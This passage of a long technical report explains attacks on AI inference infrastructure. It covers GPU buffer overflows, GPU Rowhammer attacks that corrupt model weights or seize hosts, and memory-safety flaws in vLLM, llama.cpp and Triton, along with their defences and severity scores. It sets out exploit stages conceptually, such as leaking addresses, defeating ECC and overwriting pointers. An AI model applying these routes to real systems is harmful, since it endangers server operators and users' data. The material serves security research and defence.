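Roh and colleagues used this to run system commands on the host. From there, an attacker could read other users' prompts or try to break into the operating system. They also attacked Chrome, but had to build their malicious GPU code into the browser because Chrome does not let websites run CUDA programs.

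Turning off HMM would block this route, but it would not protect host memory that a program deliberately shares with the GPU by other means. Singh and colleagues ran ten tests of out-of-bounds access on such memory, and all ten succeeded.

### What the attacks assume

| Study | GPU generation | Driver | Attacker's access | Vulnerable GPU kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | attack on an A100 (Ampere); underlying weaknesses confirmed on Volta, Turing, Ampere and Ada Lovelace | vGPU 15.4 for the attack; 470.63 to 550.67 for the weaknesses | can send requests, knows where the weights are | written for the test |
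| Roels and colleagues | Quadro T400 (Turing) | 560.35 | can send input, knows the CUDA version | assumed flaw in a test program |
| Roh and colleagues | RTX 4060 (Ada Lovelace) | 570 | can send requests to a PyTorch service | added to PyTorch |

Roh and colleagues describe their faulty kernel as similar to a known PyTorch vulnerability, but the work they cite appears to be a general 2016 study of GPU overflows. Guo and colleagues looked for evidence of real flaws and, as of 2024, knew of no exploitable overflow in a framework's GPU code. They thought such flaws probably existed because CUDA is so similar to C and C++. An earlier study had found 13 overflows in 175 other common GPU programs. Developers have since built tools to search frameworks for overflows, such as the one in *GPU-Fuzz* (2026).

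An overflow would often not give an attacker control of execution. *WarpGuard* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) classified 125 compiled CUDA files and found that 86 contained no return or indirect jump that an attacker could redirect. Only 35 contained returns, and some of those would keep the return address in a register. However, an overflow into a neighbouring buffer can still change the model's weights, because that doesn't require redirecting execution.

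### Protections and their costs

Roh and colleagues built SHELL, a defence against their own attack. A modified compiler identifies the data that a program is meant to share with the GPU and stores it separately from other data. A modified driver then blocks the GPU from accessing any other host memory.

SHELL blocked the attack and slowed a climate-data program by about 1%. Individual operations slowed more, with reserving shared memory taking about 11% longer and handling a GPU request for host memory taking 12% longer. The climate program reserved shared memory only three times, so the slowdown could be larger for a program that does so constantly. SHELL does not stop the initial overflow, and an attacker could still corrupt weights stored on the GPU.

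Almusaddar and colleagues' ShadowScope instead watches for unusual behaviour. It records how many instructions, reads and writes each GPU kernel performs in normal use, then compares later runs with that record. On a V100, a Volta GPU, with driver 535, it produced these average results:

| Attack | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mind control | 95% | 2% |
| Buffer overflow | 96% | 9% |

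A false-alarm rate of 2% is low for an experiment, but a server that handled 100 requests a second would raise two false alarms every second if each request counted as one run. ShadowScope is also better suited to catching an attack in progress than to detecting damaged weights afterwards. A model with altered weights performs the same number of operations on different numbers, so its activity would probably look normal.

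The 4.6% slowdown in the paper's abstract is for a version that adds circuits to the GPU. The researchers only simulated this version, using a GPU design from 2010, and CifarNet slowed by 9.2% in the simulation. The software version works on existing GPUs, but it needs access to performance counters that operators often disable because they can leak information. Almusaddar and colleagues report that collecting the counters slows programs down, but do not say by how much.

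A third approach is to check every memory access, to catch an overflow before it does damage. *CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this on ordinary Nvidia GPUs. The tool slowed 44 test programs, including two Llama language models, by an average of 13% and used 0.3% more memory.

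## Can faults in memory chips be used to corrupt a model?

An attacker can change a model's weights by exploiting Rowhammer, a physical weakness in memory chips, without needing an overflow or any other software bug. Researchers have done this on one type of Nvidia card and have flipped bits in the memory of several others. In every demonstration, the attacker's own code was already running on the GPU, so someone who can only send prompts or pictures to an inference server could not carry out these attacks. Someone who already controls the server's process has little use for Rowhammer, because that process can overwrite the weights directly. The likely sources of an attack are other customers who share a rented GPU and untrusted programs running under an ordinary user account.

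### How hammering flips a bit

The main memory of a computer or GPU is DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, with the cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every row many times a second. Accessing a row slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows, and if a program accesses one row often enough between two refreshes, a bit stored in a weak cell nearby can flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

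GPU drivers and operating systems isolate programs by controlling which memory addresses each one can use. Rowhammer bypasses this protection because the attacking program accesses only its own rows of memory but corrupts data in another program's rows.

Flipping a bit took about 139,000 accesses in DDR3, an older type of computer memory, and about 10,000 in its successor, DDR4, according to figures gathered by Hu, Brown and colleagues in *GDDRHammer*. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) measured about 12,300 on an RTX A6000, an Nvidia workstation card with GDDR6 graphics memory.

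Memory makers have added a defence that looks for heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers also access decoy rows to keep it busy. An attack then usually has three steps:

1. The attacker hammers memory they are allowed to use and notes which bits flip. Weak cells stay in the same place, so those bits will probably flip again.
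2. The attacker releases the memory containing a useful weak bit just before the victim's program asks for some, so that the victim's data ends up there.
3. The attacker hammers the nearby rows, which they have kept.

### Why one bit matters

Models often store their weights in a 16-bit format called FP16, which has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. The value is normally:

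(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction ÷ 1,024)

The number 0.5 has a stored exponent of 14, or 01110 in binary, and a fraction of zero. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the exponent to 11110, or 30, and the number to 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

| Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50049 |
| Seventh fraction bit, counting from the lowest | 0.53125 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
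| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |

Nearly all weights are between −2 and 2, and every FP16 number in that range has a 0 as its top exponent bit. Flipping this bit multiplies most of these weights by 65,536 and turns those with a magnitude of 1 or more into infinity or NaN. A neural network repeatedly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, so one enormous weight can outweigh thousands of normal ones, and the error spreads through the later layers.

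The damage can be even greater in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models. Because it has eight exponent bits, the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Integer formats limit the change, since one flip can alter an 8-bit integer by at most 128.

Sanghyun Hong, a co-author of Stevens and colleagues' 2017 paper, led the first systematic study of this kind of damage in 2019. Hong's team simulated the bit flips. *GPUHammer* reports that a single flip in that study could reduce a model's accuracy by up to 99%, and that almost half of the weights were susceptible.

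### Five attacks on Nvidia cards

GPUHammer, from the University of Toronto, was the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a separate graphics card. Three more followed at one conference in May 2026: GDDRHammer, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) and *GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues, 2026). That August, the Toronto group published a stronger attack, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026).

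Two protections largely determine what these attacks can do. Error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits that let memory detect and repair some flips. The IOMMU restricts which parts of the host's main memory a device such as a GPU can access.

| Attack | Attacker's starting point | Cards with flips | ECC | IOMMU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | code on a GPU shared with the victim | A6000 | off | not relevant | ruined model |
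| GPUBreach | ordinary user's code on the GPU | A6000 | off | on | control of the host |
| GDDRHammer | ordinary user's code on the GPU and host | A6000 | off | off | access to all host memory |
| GeForge | ordinary user's code on the GPU | RTX 3060, A6000 | off | off | control of the host |
| GPUThor | ordinary user's code on the GPU | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | on for the A6000, off in other tests | on or off, depending on the error | control of the host |

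### Eight flips and five ruined classifiers

GPUHammer tested four memory banks (separate blocks of rows) on each of three GPUs, for about 30 hours per bank. It found eight bits that flipped on the A6000 and none on an A100 data-centre GPU or a laptop RTX 3080.

The team then attacked five image classifiers running in PyTorch with FP16 weights. The attacker and the victim shared a GPU by taking turns on it, which is a common arrangement. Both used a memory manager that immediately gives released memory to the next program that requests it, which made it easy to place the model on a weak bit. For each of four weak bits, the team made 50 attempts and reported the worst result. They moved the model a random distance each time so that the flip hit a different weight.

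Two of the bits lined up with the top exponent bit of a weight. One cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%, and the other cut it to 0.02%. Random guessing among the 1,000 categories would score 0.1%. The other two bits lined up with the fraction, and every model lost less than 0.1 percentage points. The team also tried models with 32-bit weights, but none of the weak bits lined up with the top exponent bit, so the damage was limited.

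Reporting the worst of 50 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than a single attempt would be, but an attacker would not need all 50. With one of the two harmful bits, the models had lost over 99% of their original accuracy on average after eight attempts.

When Guo and colleagues used a software overflow to overwrite about 940 of ResNet-50's weights, the model was still correct 58% of the time. The size of a change evidently matters more than the number of weights it affects.

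### Changing the page tables instead

In GPUBreach, the attacker targets the page tables that map addresses to physical memory. Nvidia GPUs keep these tables in the same memory as other data, so their bits can flip too.

Suppose an entry in the attacker's own page table points to page 1,000, and the bit worth 16 flips from 0 to 1. The entry now points to page 1,016. If the attacker has arranged for that page to contain another of their page tables, they can edit the table as if it were ordinary data. By pointing its entries at any page they choose, they can read or change anything in GPU memory. The attack needs only one flip, and the attacker no longer has to get the victim's data onto a weak bit.

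Lin and colleagues used this access to sabotage cuBLAS, the Nvidia library that does much of the matrix arithmetic in PyTorch. They replaced one branch, an instruction that makes the GPU jump to another part of the code, with an instruction that does nothing. The library had 5,436 candidate branches, and 1,000 random attempts over 24 hours found none that ruined every model. They then searched in stages, disabling whole pages of code, then individual GPU kernels, then groups of branches, and checking when accuracy fell. This took under two hours and fewer than 100 test runs.

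The researchers found the branch using AlexNet, an old image classifier, but changing it cut the accuracy of all five models they tested from 57–80% to about 0.1%. The models still returned valid categories, and their running time changed by less than 7%.

The paper calls this attack stealthier than changing weights, because an operator can check weights against a stored copy but normally cannot see the code on the GPU. Reloading the weights alone would not repair the model. But routine tests would expose a classifier with 0.1% accuracy.

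An attacker with access to all of GPU memory could also steal secrets. In a separate test, the researchers recovered the private key in 44 of 1,000 runs of an Nvidia encryption library, although each key stayed in GPU memory for less than a millisecond.

### From the GPU to a root shell

A page-table entry on an Nvidia GPU also records whether an address is in GPU memory or in the host's main memory. An attacker who can edit the entry can therefore point it at the host's memory. This gives the GPU access to all of that memory if the IOMMU is off, but only to the areas the driver has set aside for it if the IOMMU is on.

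GPUBreach uses those permitted areas to attack the driver itself. The driver reads messages there that normally come from a trusted processor on the GPU, and it did not check each message's stated length. By forging a length, the attacker made the driver copy more data than its buffer could hold, causing an ordinary buffer overflow inside the operating-system kernel. The overflow replaced a pointer, and the driver then wrote a value to an address the attacker chose. The researchers used that write to open a root shell, which gave them full control of the machine.

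The attacker must also learn where the operating-system kernel's data is, and the paper assumes a separate leak reveals this. The overflow is a software bug, so Nvidia could fix it by checking the length. But Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used values from the GPU without checking them, and the exploit worked on driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05.

The team told Nvidia about GPUBreach in November 2025, and Nvidia replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer. Google paid the researchers a $600 reward.

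### How many cards are vulnerable?

GPUHammer found weak bits on one card, which might have been unusually bad. Hu and colleagues therefore tested 17 RTX A6000s from Nvidia's Ampere generation and eight RTX 6000s from the later Ada generation, all with ECC off. Bits flipped on 16 of the 17 Ampere cards and on none of the Ada cards.

The vulnerable cards had between 233 and 4,051 bit flips per gigabyte. In the full attack, the team took an average of 63 seconds to gain access to the host's memory, not counting the earlier search for weak bits. To confirm that the attack worked, they had the victim program print the location of its secret, which a real attacker would have had to find.

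Wan and colleagues showed that the problem also affects gaming cards, not just workstation cards. They found over 1,100 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a widely used desktop gaming card with no ECC setting. Tom's Hardware reports exactly 1,171 flips on that card and 202 on an A6000. GeForge changes the page directory, the level above the page tables, so that it points to a forged table.

GDDRHammer and GeForge can reach the host's memory only if the IOMMU is off, which is the default BIOS setting according to press coverage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

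### How GPUThor defeated error correction

ECC would have stopped all four of these attacks. The A6000 appears to store one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets it repair one flipped bit in that block and detect two. Three flips can look the same as one flip of a different bit, and the memory then "repairs" the wrong bit. An attacker therefore needs several flips in the same block to defeat ECC, and the earlier attacks were very unlikely to produce them.

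Lin and colleagues greatly increased the number of bit flips with an attack called GPUThor. The earlier attacks accessed the important rows about as often as the decoys, partly because a GPU merges repeated requests for the same data into one memory access. GPUThor avoids this merging and accesses the important rows much more often.

| Attack | Card | Flips per GB with ECC off |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 |
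| GeForge | A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 |

Variation between individual cards may explain some of the difference, but GPUThor caused more than 20 times as many bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000 as Hu and colleagues found on the worst-affected of their 16 vulnerable cards.

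The number of blocks with two flips grows roughly with the square of the total number of flips. GPUThor flipped about 57,000 bits in four banks of the A6000, which hold half a gigabyte, or 33.6 million blocks of 16 bytes. If the flips were spread at random, about 48 blocks would contain two (57,000² ÷ (2 × 33.6 million)). The researchers counted 53. For GDDRHammer's 379 flips in four banks, the same calculation gives an expected 0.002 blocks with two flips.

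Lin and colleagues then turned ECC on, but only on the A6000, because the other three cards were in the cloud and the provider did not let customers change the setting. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* therefore wrongly states that the takeover worked with ECC on all four cards.

In four banks, the team caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, about one per hour. Each error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets the GPU. The team estimates that an attacker could keep a cloud machine offline for about five and a half hours a day. Repeated errors also make the card mark itself as defective, which the A6000 did within 18 hours. A dishonest owner could therefore use the attack to claim a free replacement.

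The team also took over the host in two ways:

- **Two flips in a block.** ECC detects the error, but the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds before it stops. In that time the attacker can use the altered page table to gain root rights, which takes less than a millisecond. This works only with the IOMMU off.
- **Three flips in a block.** ECC repairs the wrong bit and the program carries on as normal. The attacker then has time to use GPUBreach's method, which works with the IOMMU on. The researchers found only one error of this kind on the A6000 with ECC on.

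Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes. The team assumed that nobody else was using the card.

Root (2026), *GPUThor*, written for the security company Kaspersky, calls this kind of attack "largely theoretical". That is reasonable for the takeover with ECC on, which needed days of preparation and has worked on one card. It is less convincing for cards with ECC off, where the GPUThor attack took 36 to 72 seconds to find a usable bit and take over the host.

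### Which types of memory have flipped?

| Memory | Cards with flips | Cards tested without flips |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6, Ampere generation | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000, RTX 3060 | A10, laptop RTX 3080, one of 17 A6000s |
| GDDR6, Ada generation | none | RTX 2000 to 6000 Ada, L4, L40 |
| GDDR6X | none | RTX 4090 |
| HBM2 and HBM2e | none | A30, A100 |

Hu and colleagues list the memory of their Ada cards as GDDR6X, although Nvidia sells those cards with GDDR6. The Next Web reports that the Toronto researchers found no bit flips on the newer GDDR7 either, but Lin and colleagues list no GDDR7 card among the cards they tested.

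Large language models in data centres mostly run on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), such as the A100 and H100. None of the five teams has flipped a bit on one of these GPUs, but Hu and colleagues cite an earlier study that caused Rowhammer flips in HBM2 chips. HBM3, used in the H100, corrects errors inside the chips, which can hide single flips and makes an attack harder.

A test that produces no bit flips is also weak evidence that a card is safe. Lin and colleagues tried GPUThor on only one gigabyte of each of the additional cards, using access patterns designed for Ampere workstation cards. Other cards may have a different built-in defence that takes a different pattern to bypass. In its notice, Nvidia lists GPUs from the Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations as possibly affected.

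### Nvidia's advice and what it costs

After GPUHammer, Nvidia advised customers to enable ECC, as reported in TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. On the A6000, ECC slows machine-learning programs by 3–10% and takes up about 6% of the card's 48 GB of memory. That 3 GB could hold the KV cache for about 20,000 tokens of Qwen3-8B. The GPUBreach team found two cloud providers that offered such cards with ECC off by default, evidently to keep the speed and memory.

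GPUThor showed that this advice was incomplete, and Nvidia updated it in August 2026. OSG (2026), a US research-computing consortium, summarises the new guidance, which is to use ECC and the IOMMU together, not to treat ECC alone as a complete defence, and to monitor memory errors and unexpected resets. Nvidia also recommends its data-centre products to customers who need more assurance. A driver update cannot fully fix the problem. The attack has no CVE number, so a tool that looks only for known CVEs will not report it.

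ECC is still worth its overhead on a vulnerable card. It stops the four earlier attacks and corrects most of the bit flips GPUThor causes. Enabling the IOMMU as well blocks the demonstrated two-flip takeover, so the attacker would need three flips, which is much rarer.

Monitoring memory errors can help because an attacker usually causes many repairable errors while looking for useful ones. But the A6000's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and it may record three flips in one block as a single successful repair. Lin and colleagues recommend that future GPUs use stronger error correction, or memory that counts accesses to each row and refreshes neighbouring rows before their bits flip.

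## How can a request take over the machine that runs the model?

The attacks on Nvidia GPUs that gave control of the host needed either code already running on the GPU or a flaw that the researchers had added. Inference servers have also had memory-safety errors that a stranger could reach over a network and might well have used to run commands on the machine. The best-documented case, an attack on vLLM that became public in February 2026, combined a bug in vLLM's own code with an older one in a video decoder that vLLM used.

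### From a stray write to a running command

An attack of this kind usually has four stages:

1. The attacker finds a memory-safety error, such as an overflow, that lets a request change memory outside its own buffer.
2. The attacker learns an address inside the running program, to get past ASLR.
3. The request overwrites a pointer that the program will later follow, such as the stored address of a function.
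4. The program follows the pointer and runs code of the attacker's choice. CPUs normally refuse to execute data, so attackers tend to use code that the program has already loaded. The C library, which almost every Linux program loads, includes a function that runs system commands.

Attackers often obtain the address first, because an overflow sent without it will probably just crash the program. An advisory about memory corruption may therefore describe a crash as certain and code execution as only possible.

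A request can also trigger a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using a block of memory after releasing it, when the block may already contain something else. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43632* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes one in llama.cpp's web server. With an optional setting that unloads the model when the server is idle, another part of the program could release the model's vocabulary while a request to split text into tokens was still using it. The record lists a crash or "potential code execution" as possible results, but only on servers that use this setting. Cyera's *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, a security company's account of ten llama.cpp flaws, notes that people commonly run this server without authentication.

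### An error message that disclosed an address

The vLLM attack, CVE-2026-22778, began with an image that the server could not open. vLLM passed images to Pillow as in-memory file objects. If Pillow didn't recognise the format, it raised an error containing Python's standard description of the object, which includes its memory address. vLLM returned the full error message to the user, so anyone who submitted an invalid image could learn an address on the server's heap.

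NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* states that this cut the number of guesses needed to defeat ASLR from 4 billion to about eight. Four billion is roughly 2³², the number of possible positions when Linux uses 32 random bits to place a program's libraries. Many Linux systems use 28 bits by default, or 268 million positions, so the 4 billion figure seems to be based on the strongest setting on ordinary 64-bit PCs.

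The second figure depends on the distance between the leaked address and the C library. Linux generally shifts a program's libraries and its large blocks of memory together, so this distance changes little from one run to the next. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565*, the leaked address was about 10.33 GB before the library. If the error message gave the file object's address as byte 130,000,000,000,000, for example, the library would start near byte 130,010,330,000,000. The remaining eight possibilities probably reflect small variations in the distance.

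A wrong guess usually crashes the program. Linux chooses new positions after a restart, but the attacker can send another bad image with the same one-in-eight chance of guessing correctly. A correct guess takes eight attempts on average, or 40 minutes if each restart takes five minutes. With one chance in 4 billion, the average would be around 40,000 years. These figures cover only the address, and the rest of the attack also has to work. An operator might notice a server that crashed several times in an hour.

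Some builds of llama.cpp could also leak addresses by writing heap pointers to the server's log, according to VulnCheck's *llama cpp b5702 b7653 out of bounds read information disclosure*. vLLM sent the address straight to the attacker, but the llama.cpp leak was harder to use because the attacker had to be able to write to the folder where the server saves its state.

### An overflow in a borrowed decoder

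vLLM read videos with OpenCV, which gets many of its video decoders from another library, FFmpeg. One of these decoders handles JPEG 2000, an image format that some videos use for their frames. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025), the official catalogue entry, describes a heap overflow in this decoder in FFmpeg versions before 8.0. The faulty code reads the part of the file that defines the picture's channels, such as red, green, blue and transparency.

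The overflow's effect depends on what lies beyond the buffer, which varies with how the software was built and how the memory manager has arranged the heap. The vLLM project's advisory gave an example of heap data that an attacker could overwrite and noted that other targets would also work. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* describes the last stage as "potential overwriting of control structures" to run commands on the host.

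Remote code execution appears to have been a practical possibility. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), which repeats the project's advisory, states that the leak and the overflow together achieve it. The route was much like that of a 2017 exploit, in which an overflow in OpenCV's own bitmap decoder opened a shell through Caffe's sample classifier. In 2026, the faulty decoder belonged to a library used by OpenCV.

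The FFmpeg bug had been public for almost five months when vLLM's advisory came out. OSV's *DEBIAN-CVE-2025-9951* (2025) gives the bug a score of 7.2, on the assumption that the attack is difficult and the attacker already has some access. The vLLM attack scored 9.8. The two scores come from different versions of CVSS, but the higher score for vLLM makes sense because its error message made the attack much easier and its default settings did not require an account.

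### Which vLLM servers were exposed

The full attack worked on vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1, and only if the server ran a model that accepted video.

By default, vLLM does not require users to identify themselves, whether it is installed as a Python package or a Docker container, so an attacker needed only to reach the server over the network. Operators can set an API key, a secret that callers must include with each request, but this did not stop the attack. vLLM's *Security* explains that the key protects only web addresses with certain prefixes, such as `/v1`. The address `/invocations`, which vLLM offers for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker service, runs the same inference functions without a key.

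This also weakens OSV's advice on the earlier flaw in which embeddings of the wrong shape crashed vLLM. OSV suggested using an API key to restrict access to trusted users, but a key alone would probably not have done so if strangers could still reach `/invocations`.

Some organisations may have run the faulty code without choosing vLLM themselves. Red Hat says the flaw could affect three of its own AI products, and it found no workaround that met its standards for ease of use and stability. The US cybersecurity agency CISA judged that attackers could automate the attack, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026).

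### Repairs that left gaps

Version 0.14.1 added a function that removes memory addresses from error messages before they reach the user. In June 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-54236 Detail* reported that several parts of the server did not use it. The developers had put the function in a general error handler, but some routes, including those that imitate Anthropic's programming interface, caught their own errors and sent their own replies. The live speech-to-text service also bypassed the handler, because it sends messages over a continuous connection that the handler does not cover.

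So a malformed image sent through the Anthropic-style interface could still reveal a heap address. Version 0.23.1rc0, a preliminary release, fixed this. A leaked address cannot run code by itself, but it would again have given an attacker the second stage of a hijack. Searching for every place that sends an error to a user would have been more reliable than fixing only the route in the original report.

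The decoder needed a separate repair. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) lists a fixed FFmpeg package for Ubuntu 24.04, but for versions 18.04, 20.04 and 22.04 it marks the repair as "too intrusive" to adapt to the older code. Even on Ubuntu 24.04, updating the system's FFmpeg might not have protected vLLM, because the usual OpenCV packages for Python contain their own copy, which the system update doesn't replace.

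### Embeddings that choose where to write

vLLM's flaw with sparse tensors, CVE-2025-62164, gives an attacker more control over the write than an ordinary overflow does. An overflow damages whatever comes after its buffer, whereas the sender of a sparse tensor supplies both the values and their positions. Among other labels, GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) therefore classes the flaw as a "write-what-where condition", meaning that the attacker may choose both the data and its destination.

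The code loaded these tensors with PyTorch's `weights_only` setting, which is meant to stop a file from running code through pickle. The setting controls which objects a file can create, but it does not make PyTorch check the positions inside a tensor. The damage happened after loading, when vLLM expanded the sparse tensor into an ordinary one.

OSV's *vLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* credits the discovery to Omri Fainaro and Bary Levy of the AXION Security Research Team. It describes a crash and "potentially" remote code execution, but does not report that anyone ran code. It also describes no address leak. However, the affected versions, 0.10.2 and 0.11.0, had the leak in image errors, which became public only in February 2026. Code execution might therefore have been easier than the advisory suggests on a server that accepted both images and embeddings.

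Records of the flaw differ on the access an attacker needed. Its score of 8.8 is for an attacker with low-level privileges, such as those of an ordinary customer. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* gives the same score but describes the route as "unauthenticated" in its explanation. That description is correct for a server with default settings. A paid service behind a well-configured gateway would more realistically require a customer's key.

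Until version 0.11.1, vLLM accepted embeddings by default. In January 2026 the project stated that turning the feature off by default was "not sufficient" (OSV, *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164*, 2026). The new notice again had a score of 8.8. That June, NVD analysed what appears to be the same remaining flaw and counted only the loss of service, which gives a score of 7.5. The score depends on whether the scorer treats possible memory corruption as a likely route to code execution.

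The records also differ on when PyTorch stopped checking positions by default. According to the 2025 advisory, this resulted from a change in version 2.8.0, but the 2026 notice dates it to roughly version 2.0 and gives speed as the reason.

### An empty tensor in llama.cpp

When machines share a model through llama.cpp's RPC server, one sends another a request to reserve a buffer, then sends commands that refer to the buffer by its memory address. The server returns these addresses in normal operation, so an attacker doesn't need an information leak to get past ASLR.

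In CVE-2026-137567, the faulty command copied one tensor to another. The server normally checked that the destination was inside its buffer, but it skipped this check if the destination tensor had no elements, possibly because an empty tensor takes up no space. It still copied data to the address in the request, which could be outside the buffer.

Faisal (2026) credits Min P. Hong of the security company SEWORKS with discovering the flaw. VulnCheck, another security company, lists a crash or code execution as the possible result in its advisory. No one had publicly demonstrated either when the flaw became known on 26 November 2026, two days after the llama.cpp project released the fix in build b12658. Faisal's headline, *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, is therefore stronger than the evidence, although an attacker who can find the server's buffers and write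 outside them already has two of the four stages.

The RPC server is off by default, so someone who runs llama.cpp on one computer is not at risk from this flaw. But the server has no authentication, so once it is running, anyone who can reach its port can send it commands. The project's documentation calls it "fragile and insecure" and warns people not to run it on an open network. Faisal points out that operators often expose it to a larger internal network than they realise.

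The same component has had similar flaws since 2024:

| CVE | Published | What the server failed to check | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-42479 | August 2024 | a memory address supplied by the client | writing to any address |
| CVE-2026-34159 | April 2026 | any limits, if the tensor named no buffer | reading and writing any memory, code execution |
| CVE-2026-78147 | August 2026 | the requested operation and its settings | limited damage, by its score |
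| CVE-2026-137567 | November 2026 | the destination, if the tensor was empty | crash or code execution |

INCIBE's *CVE-2024-42479* (2024) gives the oldest flaw a severity score of 9.8. For the April flaw, NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* describes a full bypass of ASLR and remote code execution, again because the server sent clients the addresses of its buffers. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) notes that the April fix did not cover the August flaw, and that GitHub automatically closed the report because it had gone too long without a response.

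These repairs added checks, but the server still accepts raw memory addresses from the network. It could instead give each buffer a number, accept only those numbers and work out the addresses itself. Clients could then no longer supply memory addresses, though the server would still have to check each tensor's size and position within the buffer. This change would probably require modifying both the client and the server.

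### The name of a private memory region in Triton

Triton is Nvidia's general-purpose inference server. In 2025, the security company Wiz found an attack on it that also began with an error message, although this message contained a name instead of an address. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes the attack, which targets Triton's Python backend, the component that runs models written in Python. Some of Triton's other backends rely on the Python backend, so an operator may be using it without having chosen it.

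The backend consists of two processes that exchange data through shared memory, a region that both can read and write. Triton also lets customers use shared memory to avoid sending large tensors over a network. A customer registers a region by name, and Triton then reads inputs from it or writes results to it. Wiz combined these features:

1. A very large request makes the backend run out of shared memory. The error message includes the full name of the backend's private region.
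2. The attacker registers that region as though it were their own. Triton did not check whom it belonged to.
3. Ordinary inference requests now read from the private region or write to it. It contains pointers and messages between the two processes, which the attacker can change.

Neither of the first two steps corrupts memory. The attacker gets the equivalent of an out-of-bounds write from a feature that works much as its designers intended. ASLR doesn't stop the attacker, who can find the region by its name. Changing a pointer in the region could then make the backend access memory elsewhere.

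Wiz wrote that the flaws could "potentially" give an attacker full control without logging in. It suggested two ways to get from the changed memory to code execution but withheld the details, so its post does not show that the last stage works. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), Nvidia says an attack "might lead to remote code execution". The flaw that leaks the name has a separate number, CVE-2025-23320, and SecurityWeek reports that Nvidia rated a third flaw, CVE-2025-23334, as medium severity.

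The default settings made the attack easier. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations*, the ready-made version of Triton enables the shared-memory interface and many other features that a given service may not need. NVIDIA advises operators to expose only the features they use.

Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May 2025, and Nvidia released version 25.07 with the fixes on 4 August. The next month, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23329* (2025) described another way for an attacker to identify and access the Python backend's shared memory. This record listed only denial of service as a consequence, and Nvidia fixed the flaw in version 25.08. Requiring a login in front of Triton would have made these attacks harder, but Rapid7's *CVE-2026-24207* describes a later bug that let attackers bypass Triton's authentication and might also have led to code execution.

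### Why similar attacks have different scores

| Flaw | CVSS score | Attack complexity | Privileges needed | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, image error and video decoder | 9.8 | low | none | reported as achieved |
| vLLM, sparse embeddings | 8.8 | low | low | judged possible |
| Triton, out-of-bounds write | 8.1 | high | none | judged possible |
| llama.cpp RPC server, empty tensor | 9.3 | low | none | judged possible |

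The first three scores use CVSS 3.1 and assume the same maximum damage, so they differ only because of the complexity and privileges in the table. *CVE-2025-23319*, from Hungary's national cybersecurity institute (NKI), lists high complexity for Triton. With that rating, the vLLM video attack would also have scored 8.1.

Such different ratings are hard to justify. Both attacks start with an error message and require the attacker to corrupt the right data, and the vLLM attack also depends on the layout of the heap. The vLLM advisory described a complete attack and Wiz did not, which may have influenced the scorers. The embeddings flaw would have scored 9.8 if its scorers had assumed that the server required no authentication, which is vLLM's default.

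The llama.cpp score of 9.3 uses CVSS 4.0. Faisal gives 9.8 for the same flaw, which is very probably its score under version 3.1. An operator who ranks all four flaws by score could therefore get a different order by switching between the two llama.cpp scores, even though the risk is the same.

### Control of the server and control of the machine

Code that an attacker runs in this way has the same rights as the server process. It can usually read the model files and users' prompts, and it can alter the answers. Wiz also warned that attackers could use a compromised Triton server to reach other systems on an organisation's network.

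An attacker may need another step to gain full control of the machine. If the server runs under an account with limited rights, the attacker has the same limits unless they find a flaw in the operating system. If the server runs in a container, the attacker's commands run there too, and the attacker must escape the container to affect the host. Before the Triton report, Wiz had disclosed two flaws in Nvidia's software that allow such an escape, CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2025-23266.

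## How can a model file or an internal message run an attacker's code?

Pickle, Python's usual format for saving objects, lets an attacker run code without the steps an overflow attack requires: finding a memory error, learning an address and redirecting the program. A pickle file is a small program for rebuilding objects, and its instructions can call any function that Python can import. The file gives the function's name and Python finds the address, so ASLR does not prevent the attack. Developers have used pickle for model files, which people download from strangers, and for messages between a server's own processes.

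### What happens when a pickled model loads

Suppose a developer downloads a bird classifier in PyTorch's usual format. The file is a ZIP archive containing the weights and a pickle that describes how to assemble them. Loading it normally works like this:

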